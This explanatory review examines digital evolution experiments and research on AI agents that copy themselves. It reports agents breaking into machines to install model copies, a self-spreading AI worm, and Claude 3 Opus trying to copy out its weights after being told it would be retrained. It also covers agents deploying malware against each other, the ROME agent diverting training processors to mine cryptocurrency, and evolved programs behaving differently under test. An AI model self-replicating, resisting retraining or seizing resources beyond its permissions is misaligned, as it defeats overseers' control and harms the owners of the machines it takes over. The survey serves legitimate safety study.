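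The paper addresses the possible objection that its design "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions, arguing that evolutionary theory requires exactly such intermediate advantages. The size of the advantages is more open to criticism. Nelson and Sanford reported in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* that no new logic functions evolved in Avida when mutations changed fitness by about 7.5% or less. Sanford is a known critic of evolutionary theory, but the criticism doesn't depend on his views, because a doubling of processor time is an enormous benefit for a few mutations. The experiment shows that selection can assemble a complex function through many small changes, but how often it does so depends on the rewards set for each function.

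### Replicators from random code

Ray and Lenski's team each began with a hand-written program that copied itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. It used a tiny programming language, BFF, in which ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions and nearly all the rest do nothing. The computer did not score the strings or select among them. In each round it paired them at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program and separated the halves again. A running program could overwrite any part of the joined string, so both halves could change.

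Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. They inferred this from how well the whole population compressed, since many copies of one program compress into far less space than the same number of random programs. Only 3 in 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 rounds, which suggested that the initial random programs seldom included a successful replicator. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other.

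Two years later an overlapping team revised that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a test that detects self-copying programs directly, which let them separate the first appearance of a replicator from its spread. In the variant of the language they mainly used, interacting programs produced the first replicator after about 5 million programs on average, compared with 29 million when bytes were drawn completely at random. But when the researchers made half of the bytes instructions, random drawing took only 450,000 programs, and with one further adjustment 94,000. With the adjusted mix of bytes, gradual mutation was also faster than interaction, but with an unadjusted mix it was far slower. John Koza had earlier found self-replicating programs by random search in Lisp, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts.

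Interaction is still necessary for a takeover, because a program that never interacts with another has nothing to copy itself onto, but its special role in creating replicators now looks doubtful. The rarity of replicators among the programs that a process tries matters more, and this varies greatly between languages. In one version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, while a variant they devised needed only 25. Hand-written replicators spread quickly in both SUBLEQ and the variant, but no replicator arose from random code in either, even after billions of executions.

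### Copying and computing in 32 bytes

The same research group at Google then set tasks for programs that began as random code (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*). The programs used the instruction set of the Z80, a commercial processor from the 1970s. The experiment started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, in 32 separate groups. Each group had its own formula to calculate, such as the square or cube of the input plus other terms. A program that gave the right answer for three inputs became more likely to be joined to another program and run, which gave it a chance to reproduce. To do so, it still had to contain code that would copy it into its partner's half of the memory.

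The first successful replicators were chains of paired instructions, each pair copying two bytes. A full chain occupied all 32 bytes and left no room for calculation, so the number of tasks solved fell as these programs spread. Later, a design using the LDIR instruction took over. LDIR copies a whole block of memory once the program has set the starting point and destination. This design needed only a few bytes, and the number of tasks solved then grew.

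The compact design also withstood mutation better, so it eventually won even when solving tasks brought no benefit, though more slowly. When the team removed LDIR and all its close relatives except one that copies a single byte, a compact copying loop evolved around that instruction. This loop consistently replaced the long chains when solving tasks brought a benefit, but without that benefit the change was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

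Harder formulas required intermediate steps, as EQU had in Avida, so code that worked on an easy formula had to reach a group with a harder one. Programs normally met neighbours from their own group, but in 5% of encounters the partner could come from anywhere. Without this exchange, no group solved anything beyond the simplest, straight-line formulas. Neither devoting the entire population to one formula nor giving partial credit for nearly right answers helped much.

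Programs that had to copy themselves solved fewer of the hard tasks. When the system did the copying instead, programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation. Someone who only wants good solutions would do better with a built-in copying rule.

Cicala and colleagues also penalised programs for taking many steps during the test. Most of the savings came from programs that stopped as soon as they had an answer. In a minority of simulations, some programs evolved to stop early only during the test. During the test, one of the processor's registers (small storage slots) held the input, which was nonzero in 15 of 16 cases. When programs met to reproduce, the register always held zero. The researchers had not intended this difference as a signal, but programs that responded to it could save steps during the test and still run their copying code afterwards. Avida programs have also evolved to behave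 differently under test.

### When stealing is possible

In the simple model of greedy and restrained programs, the greedy ones always win. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a similar conflict among 16,384 random Z80 programs. Each program received 24 units of energy per round, and each instruction used one unit. Paired programs ran at the same time, and the one with more energy was more likely to execute the next instruction. A good replicator could be as short as 11 bytes, so a program could copy itself and still save energy for later rounds.

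The researchers added a STEAL instruction, which takes energy from a program's partner, delivers 80% of it to the thief and destroys the rest. A program ends an encounter with more energy if it steals, whatever its partner does, yet stealing remained limited even when partners met at random and had no memory of earlier encounters. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the energy that copying requires, because theft can exhaust a pair before the thief has finished reproducing. Programs that don't steal build up reserves, run faster in later encounters and can overwrite a thief before the thief finishes copying itself.

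Theft was limited, but it still occurred. In one set of runs, where the team made STEAL easier to evolve, thieves averaged about 8% to 31% of the population, depending on how much they took at a time. The efficiency of theft made little difference. The paper calls programs that don't steal "cooperative", though they too reproduce by replacing their partner's code with their own.

The outcome also depended on when energy determined who would reproduce. In a simplified model, Jha and colleagues fixed this moment either before or after an encounter. Thieves took over if it came after, because they could win with the energy they had just stolen, and cooperators took over if it came before. When the researchers let the timing evolve as well, cooperators won as long as mutual theft did not increase the total energy, and they kept a substantial share even when it did.

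When some places supplied more energy than others, randomly mixed populations stayed simple and poor in energy. Populations whose programs interacted only with their neighbours evolved more complex replicators in the energy-rich areas, and these replicators later spread into poorer areas.

### How much did the designers decide?

Shorter programs are the most familiar result of these experiments, but they evolve only where length is a disadvantage. Short programs won in Tierra when every program received equal processor time, and compact copying routines won among Z80 programs that had just 32 bytes. In Avida, longer programs receive proportionally more processor time, and programs tended to grow before they evolved the logic function EQU. Among the first programs to perform EQU, the longest had 356 instructions.

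Parasitism requires that one program can use another's code or other resources. In Tierra, Ray allowed every program to execute its neighbours' code, and parasites appeared in run after run. In the 2003 Avida experiment, each program ran only its own code, and Lenski and colleagues reported no parasites. An arms race between hosts and parasites requires both to keep producing variants that can spread. Even then it may not last, because novelty in such systems tends to level off.

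It is harder to design an environment that stops programs from exploiting accidental features. Z80 programs evolved early on to copy themselves through the stack, an area of memory for temporary storage, because the simulated processor happened to start the stack at the far end of the partner's code. The register that revealed the test was another accidental feature. Any regular difference in the surroundings can affect which programs leave copies, whether or not the designers noticed it. The designers' rules therefore made some outcomes likely, but the designers could not foresee which particular programs would evolve.

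### Would ordinary software evolve like this?

One objection is that these worlds were built to permit evolution, whereas ordinary machine code breaks easily when changed. Ray made Tierra's language harder to break by giving it only 32 instructions, with no numbers attached to them. Core War's language appears to have about ten instructions, but he estimated that it has about 100 billion if each combination of an instruction and its numbers is counted separately. He also made jumps search for matching markers instead of using exact memory addresses, so that they could still find their targets after the code had moved. Avida uses a similar method.

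The Z80 experiments show that real machine code is not always too brittle to evolve, which answers part of the objection. The processor's designers had no reason to make its code evolvable, yet replicators arose in it from random bytes and then improved. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also obtained replicators in code for another commercial processor, the Intel 8080.

But the simulated environment was very forgiving. If a Z80 program referred to an address outside the small shared memory, the simulator converted it to one inside. A faulty program could damage itself or its partner, but it could not crash the system. The programs were also short enough for a working replicator to arise by chance. An ordinary application may be millions of bytes long, and the operating system usually stops it from using memory that does not belong to it. Random changes are very unlikely to turn such an application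 into a better replicator.

This objection is weaker for AI agents because a language model can choose how to edit its own scaffold, rather than flipping bits at random, and can test an altered version before copying it. The digital experiments are therefore weak evidence about how quickly agents would change. They are better evidence about which changes spread once enough of the variants work: ones that save a scarce resource, use another program's code or respond to a difference that the designers overlooked.

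## Do AI agents already copy themselves, vary and inherit?

Ray wrote the first program in Tierra so that it could copy itself. Companies don't build language models to copy themselves, so researchers have had to test whether agents based on them can do it. The success rates are hard to compare because some researchers asked the agent only to copy itself, while others also asked it to break into the machine that would hold the copy.

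### Tests of the separate steps

To copy itself, an agent that carries its own model has to find a suitable machine, gain the ability to run programs there, transfer its weights and scaffold, and get the model working. The lineage continues only if the new copy can do the same.

Researchers at Fudan University in China began by testing whether AI agents could copy themselves, using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In their early work, Llama3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B had success rates of 50% to 90%, according to Freiberger's news report *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate*. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, or weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later study Qwen2.5-32B, less than half as large, succeeded in 70% of attempts. That agent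 had direct access to the target machine, so it did not have to break in.

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers more of the cycle but tests each part separately. It has tasks for obtaining money and computing power, getting weights out of a company's systems, installing a model on a new machine and keeping it running there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. That is a lenient standard, since an agent with a 7% chance per attempt would meet it. A model could also pass every task separately and still fail to complete them in a row.

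### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade combined the two halves by telling an agent, in each run, to break into a second machine and install a working model and scaffold there. The second machine ran a web application with one deliberate security flaw, and no human helped during the run. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

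The Qwen models copied their own weights, while the Claude and GPT models installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B because they could not copy their own, which stay on their companies' servers. The headline rates exclude the many runs that ended in a refusal.

| Model | Weights it installed | Success when it did not refuse | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
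| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 0% (0 of 85) | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0% (0 of 25) | 0% |

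There were few runs, so the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%. But the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, which came out only nine months later, is too large to be chance.

Installing the model on the target was harder than breaking into it. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs that it did not refuse, but left a working copy in only six. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 64% of its runs and left a working copy in 19%.

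A copy that answers requests may still be unable to copy itself, so the team also tested whether copies could make further copies. They saved the state of a machine that Qwen3.5-122B had set up, started the copy there and gave it a new target. It succeeded in 9% of runs, and the next generation succeeded in 6%. With one attempt at each step, a lineage would complete all three steps about once in a thousand tries. Each target had a different flaw, so the falling rates don't show that the copies were getting worse.

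In a separate demonstration, the team started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States, installed its own weights and scaffold, and passed on the original prompt. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next one to a machine in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The last copy was working when the researchers stopped it. A success rate can't be estimated from this one successful chain.

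The test machines were much easier targets than most real servers. They had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and each stored login details where an intruder could find them. The prompt also named the target, and every target had the expensive graphics processors (GPUs) that these models need. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable machines with such GPUs would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

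A worm study from June 2026 used a more varied network. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, the worm generated a method of attack for each machine it encountered, whereas ordinary worms carry a fixed one. It ran an open-weight model on the machines it had taken over. The researchers kept it in an isolated network and withheld some details to prevent misuse.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, gives success rates for what appears to be the same study. The agent found a vulnerability about 80% of the time, exploited it in about 53% of those cases and copied itself in 88% of the cases where the exploit worked. Multiplying these rates gives about 37% for the full sequence. The agent had ready-made tools for copying, so the 88% isn't evidence that it could have done that step alone, and Palisade's agents often failed there.

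### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argue that small models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes. If they can, self-replication matters more than it would if copies could run only on scarce, expensive servers.

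Their evidence comes from three experiments. In the first, they bought 15 TV boxes for $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter model among them, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes. The researchers had installed the model by hand, so the experiment showed that the boxes could host a model but not that a model could copy itself onto them.

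Another experiment tested installation on unfamiliar equipment. An agent using Qwen3.5-9B got a different model, Llama3.1-8B, working on eight of nine types of hardware.

For the full cycle, the researchers used a larger model, GLM-5.2, on an isolated network of eight machines. GLM-5.2 spread an 8-billion-parameter model to all eight in four of five runs and to seven in the other. The machines were simulated Android devices with an open connection that required no password, according to Centrum.cz. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) explains that the researchers left out the break-in because they thought earlier studies had already covered it.

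Together, these results don't show that a small model can copy itself from one real household device to another. GLM-5.2 completed the cycle but spread a different model instead of itself. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the steps, but Zhou and Freeman found that they make mistakes when combining them.

If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they are forecast to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, and small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon after. The forecast about replicators also assumes that what works on open, simulated devices will work on real ones. Even then, the replicators would take days to double in number.

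The post followed a September warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be able to hijack the entire internet within a year (The Korea Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*, 2026). Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026). In the same report, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the likelihood of AI models spreading autonomously is unknown, but neither zero nor guaranteed. Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*

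Martin's criticism applies more to the forecast than to the experiments, whose simplifications Zhou and Freeman acknowledge. Two million hijacked devices, about the size of the real Kimwolf network, could run about 133,000 copies of the divided model. By Anthropic's estimate, together they would have no more computing power than about 40 high-end GPUs. The difficulty would be removing so many scattered copies.

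### Do agents copy themselves without being asked?

In all these experiments, a person told the agent to spread. Air and colleagues therefore separate capability from propensity, which is whether an agent tries to copy itself. They cite a study in which more than half of the tested models attempted replication when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under operational pressure. In another study, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that said its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the conditions, compared with 0.5% in a control group.

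Specific circumstances prompted these attempts. UK AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even though the models' measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

An agent can also release self-replicating software without copying itself. In a test described in SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, Anthropic gave three Claude agents conflicting goals for the same piece of software. The agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another, but their number stayed at three.

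Agents can evolve without wanting to reproduce, just as a computer virus copies itself without wanting to. An instruction in an agent's files to copy itself can replace the desire, provided the agent passes that instruction to its copies.

### Carrying the weights or only the text files

An agent can avoid moving a large model by copying only the files that make it distinctive. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program. Anyone can download the program, and it runs on an outside model. A few text files, about 50 KB in total, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another by describing its character and aims. The weights of the model Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 GB, more than two million times as much.

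The essay imagines an owner who asks her agent to copy itself. The agent uses her account to rent a server, downloads OpenClaw there, adds its own files and starts the program, which results in two agents with the same character and aims. The essay considers each step well within the reach of current models, but it presents personality self-replicators as a coming threat and cites no observed case.

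Agents that call a provider's model would be much easier to copy than agents that carry their own weights, but they would depend more on others. They need a working account with the provider, which someone has to pay for, and the provider can refuse their requests or change the model. A server host that notices such an agent can also shut it down, though from outside it may look like any other web application that calls a language model. An agent with its own weights can run without a model provider but needs a machine powerful enough for the model.

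The difference could shrink as open-weight models improve, because a personality self-replicator could switch to a model running on a machine it controls. According to an author comment on *Personality Self-Replicators*, open models were still too weak at long tasks, so the few companies with stronger models had a powerful means of intervention. In Palisade's results, published two months later, open-weight models completed one such task, but at modest rates and on easy targets.

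### What a copy inherits

The weights of Qwen3.5-122B contain nearly a trillion binary digits. A computer can confirm that it copied them all correctly by calculating a short code, called a checksum, from both the original and the copy and comparing the two codes. If the computer made errors as often per digit as *E. coli* does in copying its genome, each copy would contain around 250 errors.

In Palisade's four-machine chain, every copy had the same weights and prompt. For agents to evolve, differences must come from something other than copying errors.

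Heritable differences could come from the text files. An agent can rewrite its instructions or add to its record of past events, and the essay counts both as mutation. A copy inherits the change if its parent passes on the altered file. Even a small edit could matter, since in Palisade's tests rewording a prompt could determine whether a model refused the task. If one copy in a chain received wording that led to fewer refusals and passed it on, that copy and its descendants would have an advantage.

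Zhou and Freeman tested the inheritance of memory directly. Agents running on Qwen3.5-9B left notes for their successors about which installation methods had worked and which had failed. The first generation succeeded in 45% of attempts, and later generations in 61% to 84%.

This improvement does not require selection. If every agent leaves one successor, and every successor does better because of the notes, average performance rises even though no variant has out-reproduced another. In the Price equation, the gain would appear in the transmission term. Selection would also act if agents with better notes left more successors.

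Variation could also come from changes to the weights, either through fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or through rounding them to fit a smaller machine. An agent that copies its own weights passes these changes on, but one that downloads a fresh copy from the internet does not. Some of Palisade's agents, most often those using Opus 4.6, chose to download Qwen's weights from the public site Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the first machine. This made no difference to the result because nobody had altered the weights.

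An agent may also switch to another model, which could change its abilities more than any edit. Copies inherit this choice if it is in a settings file. A company's update to its model is a change in the agents' environment and isn't inherited.

Some differences between copies disappear after one generation. Palisade's agents put files in different places and wrote different startup scripts on each new machine. An agent that copied its parent's script would inherit that difference, but these agents often worked out their own arrangement, so the difference was lost. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so two identical agents can behave differently, and one may succeed by luck with nothing better to pass on.

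Inheritance can fail in a more basic way when an agent installs a different model. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs but did not pass on that skill, because its copies ran on Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 19% of its own. GLM-5.2 likewise spread a much smaller model in Anthropic's experiment. These runs measure how well one model can install another, but only the runs in which Qwen copied Qwen show a complete agent reproducing.

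Agents may also have less clear lines of descent than bacteria. The essay points out that personality self-replicators can split and combine freely, so an agent might take its aims from one agent's files and its working methods from another's.

### How well does a character survive a change of model?

A persona is a character that a language model adopts, with its own way of speaking and its own claims about what it is. It depends on both the prompt and the weights, so copying the prompt to a different model might not reproduce it. *Persona self-replication experiment* tested whether a persona could be transferred to new weights.

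The researchers took a Reddit prompt describing an "awakened" AI and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations so that it readily adopted this persona. They then asked the persona what a successor should preserve. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, they turned its answers into 50 new conversations and fine-tuned an unaltered GPT-4o on them.

To measure the result, they removed the prompt and asked each model to rate seven possible identities from −2 to +2. The score was the rating for the awakened identity minus the average for the other six. The unaltered model scored −1.08, the parent +0.88 and the offspring +1.38. The fine-tuning had therefore changed the weights in the intended direction, perhaps further in the offspring than in the parent, although each score came from only four trials.

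The parent was also shown pairs of answers, one from itself and one from another model, and asked which was its own. When the offspring had the prompt, the parent picked its own answer over the offspring's 29 times out of 50, which is not reliably better than guessing. When the offspring had no prompt, the parent was right 49 times. The prompt evidently carried much of the persona's recognisable style.

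A comparison with the unaltered GPT-4o makes the result harder to interpret. When that model used the prompt, the parent identified its own answer only 11 times out of 50 and usually mistook GPT-4o's answer for its own. The parent could tell the two apart but thought the imitation more authentic, so a persona may be a poor judge of its own copies. An earlier version of the test had a similar problem, as the parent tended to choose exaggerated versions of itself.

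Moving the persona to a different company's model was less successful. Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from +0.25 to +0.42 after the same training. When given the prompt, it still passed the recognition test, because the parent did no better than guessing. The experiment suggests that fine-tuning could copy a persona, but it covers only one generation, and the researchers set up the whole process.

### Personas that users spread

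The awakened persona resembles personas that had already appeared among GPT-4o users in 2025, which Adele Lopez described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). They spoke in a mystical style about consciousness and recursion, and some users became intensely attached to them. The personas encouraged these users to post prompts online. When other people pasted the prompts into their own conversations, a similar persona could appear.

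If that is what happened, the prompt was the replicator, and users copied it because the model's behaviour persuaded them to. Such personas needed no server access or technical skill, and they were spreading outside any laboratory. *Persona self-replication experiment* describes this kind of replication as firmly established.

Whether they evolved is much less certain. Similar personas could have arisen independently rather than by descent, because many people were having similar conversations with the same model. Users also wrote and edited prompts themselves, and observers are most likely to find the prompts that became popular. Demonstrating selection would require tracing which prompt came from which and showing that inherited differences affected how often people reposted each prompt. *Persona self-replication experiment* does not provide this evidence.

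The end of the episode is better documented. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, trained its models not to support these personas, redirected suspicious conversations to another model and eventually removed GPT-4o from its chat service. The prompts are still online, but users who tried them on other models generally did not get the same persona.

### Has anyone seen selection among agents?

None of these sources documents differential reproduction over many generations outside a laboratory. The longest clearly recorded lineage is Palisade's chain of one founder and three successive copies, all with identical weights and prompts. Zhou and Freeman's note-passing agents inherited useful differences, but this was in a controlled test, and there was no evidence that better notes led to more offspring.

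The lack of reports is stronger evidence against agents that carry their own weights than against personality self-replicators. An agent that carries its weights must move a very large file and keep a powerful processor busy, and a network operator could notice both, although Air and colleagues point out that companies routinely move models between machines for legitimate reasons. A personality self-replicator moves only a few pages of text, so a small population could exist without anyone recognising it.

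Such a population might also fail. In the comments on *Personality Self-Replicators*, the essayist notes that many evolutionary lineages die out, and that the outcome would depend on how well the average altered copy does compared with its parent. He put the chance that these agents would cause serious harm in 2026 at below 20%, excluding scams that people start themselves. One commenter gave a 50% chance that they would appear by the end of the year.

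## What decides how fast a self-replicating agent multiplies?

A self-replicating agent has to pay for the processor and model that each copy needs, and each copy might be noticed and shut down. A simple budget of income, costs and removals is enough to predict whether a population of agents grows, how quickly, and at what size it stops growing.

### A copy's budget

Suppose each copy earns y dollars a day and pays m dollars a day to keep running. It spends everything left over on new copies, which cost C dollars each. Its birth rate, the number of new copies it makes per day, is then

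b = (y − m)/C

The removal rate h is the chance per day that a copy disappears because someone shuts it down or it fails. The growth rate is r = b − h. The reproduction number, R0 = b/h, is the average number of copies that one copy makes before it disappears, while resources are still plentiful.

If y = 12, m = 8, C = 20 and h = 0.05 (invented numbers), each copy has $4 a day to spare, so it pays for a new copy every five days and b is 0.2. The population grows at r = 0.15 a day and doubles in 4.6 days. An average copy lasts 20 days, long enough to pay for four others, so R0 is 4. If the removal rate rises to 0.25, an average copy lasts four days and disappears before it has paid for its replacement. R0 falls to 0.8, and the population halves about every two weeks.

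The growth rate measures speed, while R0 is the factor by which removals would have to increase to stop the growth. One variant can grow faster than another and still have a lower R0. Suppose a variant spends less on setting up its copies, so that each costs $5 but has a 0.6 chance per day of failing. It grows at 0.2 a day, faster than the original, but its R0 is only 1.33. If defenders doubled the removal rates of both variants, the cheaper variant would die out and the original would still grow at 0.1 a day.

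*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets two similar conditions for an agent that supports itself without a human sponsor. Its expected income must cover its running costs, and new copies must appear faster than anyone takes copies down. The paper counts the model, outside tools, server rental, transaction fees and work wasted on failed attempts as running costs. Combining the two conditions gives a stricter one. A population grows only if y is greater than m + hC, because each copy must also earn the cost of replacing itself before it is taken down. In the example, this raises the income each copy needs from $8 to $9 a day.

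The formula doesn't work for agents that break into machines instead of renting them. For these agents, C can be close to zero in money, and the time it takes to find a machine and install a copy limits the birth rate. Palisade also built a simulator from the times and success rates in its break-in experiments. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that one simulated agent left 13,000 copies within twelve hours, which works out to a doubling every 53 minutes. The simulator has an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

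### Crowding

If copies compete for the same limited pool of customers, each one earns less as their number N rises. Suppose each copy's income in dollars is y = 12/(1 + N/1000). Growth stops when income falls to the $9 that a copy needs to replace itself, which happens at about 333 copies. Ecologists call this number the carrying capacity.

Now a variant appears that costs $7 a day to run instead of $8. At 333 copies, the original is only just replacing itself, but the variant has $2 a day to spare and grows at 0.05 a day. As the variant spreads, the total rises and each copy's income falls below $9 a day, so the original starts to decline. Without anyone intending it, selection produces a cheaper agent and a larger population, which settles at 500 copies earning $8 a day each. At that income, the original earns just enough to cover its running costs, so it can't afford new copies and disappears.

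The rule behind this result comes from the ecologist David Tilman. When several types compete for one limiting resource, the winner is the type that can keep reproducing at the lowest level of that resource. A theoretical biologist who writes as alexwasburne applies the rule to AI tools competing for customers and expects small, specialised models to win because they need less computing power for a given task.

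Low costs alone don't guarantee that. In this example, a model that costs half as much to run but also earns half as much at every population size would stop growing at 200 copies. It would lose to the original, which can still grow at that point. The rule also assumes a single shared resource. Agents that earn money from different customers can coexist, as animals with different diets do.

### Fast copying or low running costs?

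A variant can improve its budget by lowering the cost of making a copy or the cost of running, and which saving helps more depends on how crowded the environment is. For example, one variant of the original agent might halve the cost of a copy from $20 to $10 but still cost $8 a day to run. Another might cost $7 a day to run but still spend $20 on each copy.

| | Cheap copies (m = 8, C = 10) | Cheap running (m = 7, C = 20) |
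|---|---|---|
| Growth rate when there are few copies | 0.35 a day | 0.20 a day |
| Income needed to replace itself | $8.50 a day | $8.00 a day |
| Carrying capacity | 412 copies | 500 copies |

In an empty market, the variant with cheap copies multiplies much faster than the thrifty variant. Its lead shrinks as income falls, and above 333 copies the thrifty variant multiplies faster. If nothing disturbs the population, the thrifty variant eventually replaces the other.

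Biologists call the first kind of selection r-selection, after the symbol for growth rate, and the second K-selection, after the symbol for carrying capacity. Weeds that scatter thousands of seeds on bare ground are a standard example of r-selection, and slow-growing forest trees are a standard example of K-selection.

Writers disagree about which kind of selection would shape personality self-replicators, the agents that copy only a few text files and use an outside model. Some expect strong r-selection (selection for fast reproduction), because copying the files takes almost no resources. They think any niche that can support a few such agents will fill up almost at once, as will the niches next to it. Others think slower, more efficient agents could also survive, perhaps later.

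Judging by the budget, both could be right, at different times. If copies are nearly free, the empty phase is short, and after that running costs decide almost everything. An agent that pays a company for every call to a powerful model has high running costs, so selection would favour making fewer calls or using a cheaper model. Deletions could prolong the empty phase. If providers delete most of the copies every few weeks, the market keeps emptying and the fast copiers keep their advantage.

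Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, ran one of the few tests in which a self-replicating program manages its own budget. Their program, which does not use a language model, rents a server, shares freely licensed videos from it and keeps its money in a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours it checks its funds and can extend its lease, rent a server for a copy of itself, or, if it has less than two days left, send its remaining money to the richest copy it knows of. They tested the program on a simulated Bitcoin network and server market.

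With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days and was extinct by day 153. With a simulated income, it survived for the full 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. The researchers set a generous income of ten times the rent, partly because about half of the simulated payments failed. The income also grew with the number of servers, so there was no crowding. Their computer could not run many more than 60 servers, so they suspended the income when the fleet reached 60 and restored it when the fleet fell to 40.

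Each program inherited a "caution" value, with small random changes, that determined how large a reserve it kept after paying for a copy. The researchers expected less cautious programs to reproduce faster while income was coming in and more cautious ones to survive better when it paused. After the first 200 days, the less cautious half had about 50% more births per day during the periods with income. But the more cautious half survived no better in the pauses, and its death rate was slightly higher. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution, and suspect that the pauses were too short for reserves to matter.

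The difference in births is expected in an environment with plenty of money. It is less clear that the population evolved in that direction. On day 450, the least cautious group made up about 40% of the fleet and the most cautious about 43%. This was also a single run, and the program moved each new caution value partway back towards the starting value, which works against selection.

### Where would the money come from?

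Income is the weakest part of the case for self-supporting agents. Qu and colleagues think such agents are a near-term possibility but concede there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, on which the agent Manus completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. Newer agents would probably do better, but the benchmark doesn't measure profit, and an agent can finish a job and still lose money on it.

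In a more encouraging example, an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. Another model reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $24 a day. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would have about $5 a day left, before paying for server rental and failed work. The figures come from different systems, so this shows only how thin the margin might be.

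Competition could reduce the agent's profit margin. A company can use the same model to write the same blog posts without having to hide, move between servers or pay extra to suppliers that don't vet their customers. If many companies do so, the price of the work will fall towards their running costs, which may be lower than the agent's. But the agent has no staff to pay and can ignore laws and contracts.

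Each server in the seedbox program cost €98 for 30 days, so it had to earn €3.27 a day to break even. Storage on the fleet cost €241 per terabyte per month, roughly ten times the commercial price. Dogariu and Pouwelse accept that the program can't compete as general storage, but they see a market among people who would pay more to store material that ordinary hosts might remove. Self-replicating agents in general may likewise earn the most from work that lawful competitors refuse.

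Identity checks limit agents' ability to earn and spend money. In AISI's *RepliBench* tests in 2025, models were good at renting suitable machines and handling cryptocurrency, and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. All of them failed a task that required a fake identity document and a matching selfie, a failure that would have kept them out of ordinary banking. AISI expected later models to do much better, since image generators had already improved. Agents can also avoid some of these checks by using cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues point out that whoever holds a wallet's key controls it, and that some model providers and server hosts accept cryptocurrency.

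Stealing resources lowers an agent's costs but gives the victim a reason to look for the agent. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes ROME, an agent built by researchers associated with Alibaba, which diverted processors meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The cloud service's firewall detected a burst of security violations. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reports on a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents for cryptomining. An agent that takes over someone else's model no longer pays for its own, which may be the largest item in its budget.

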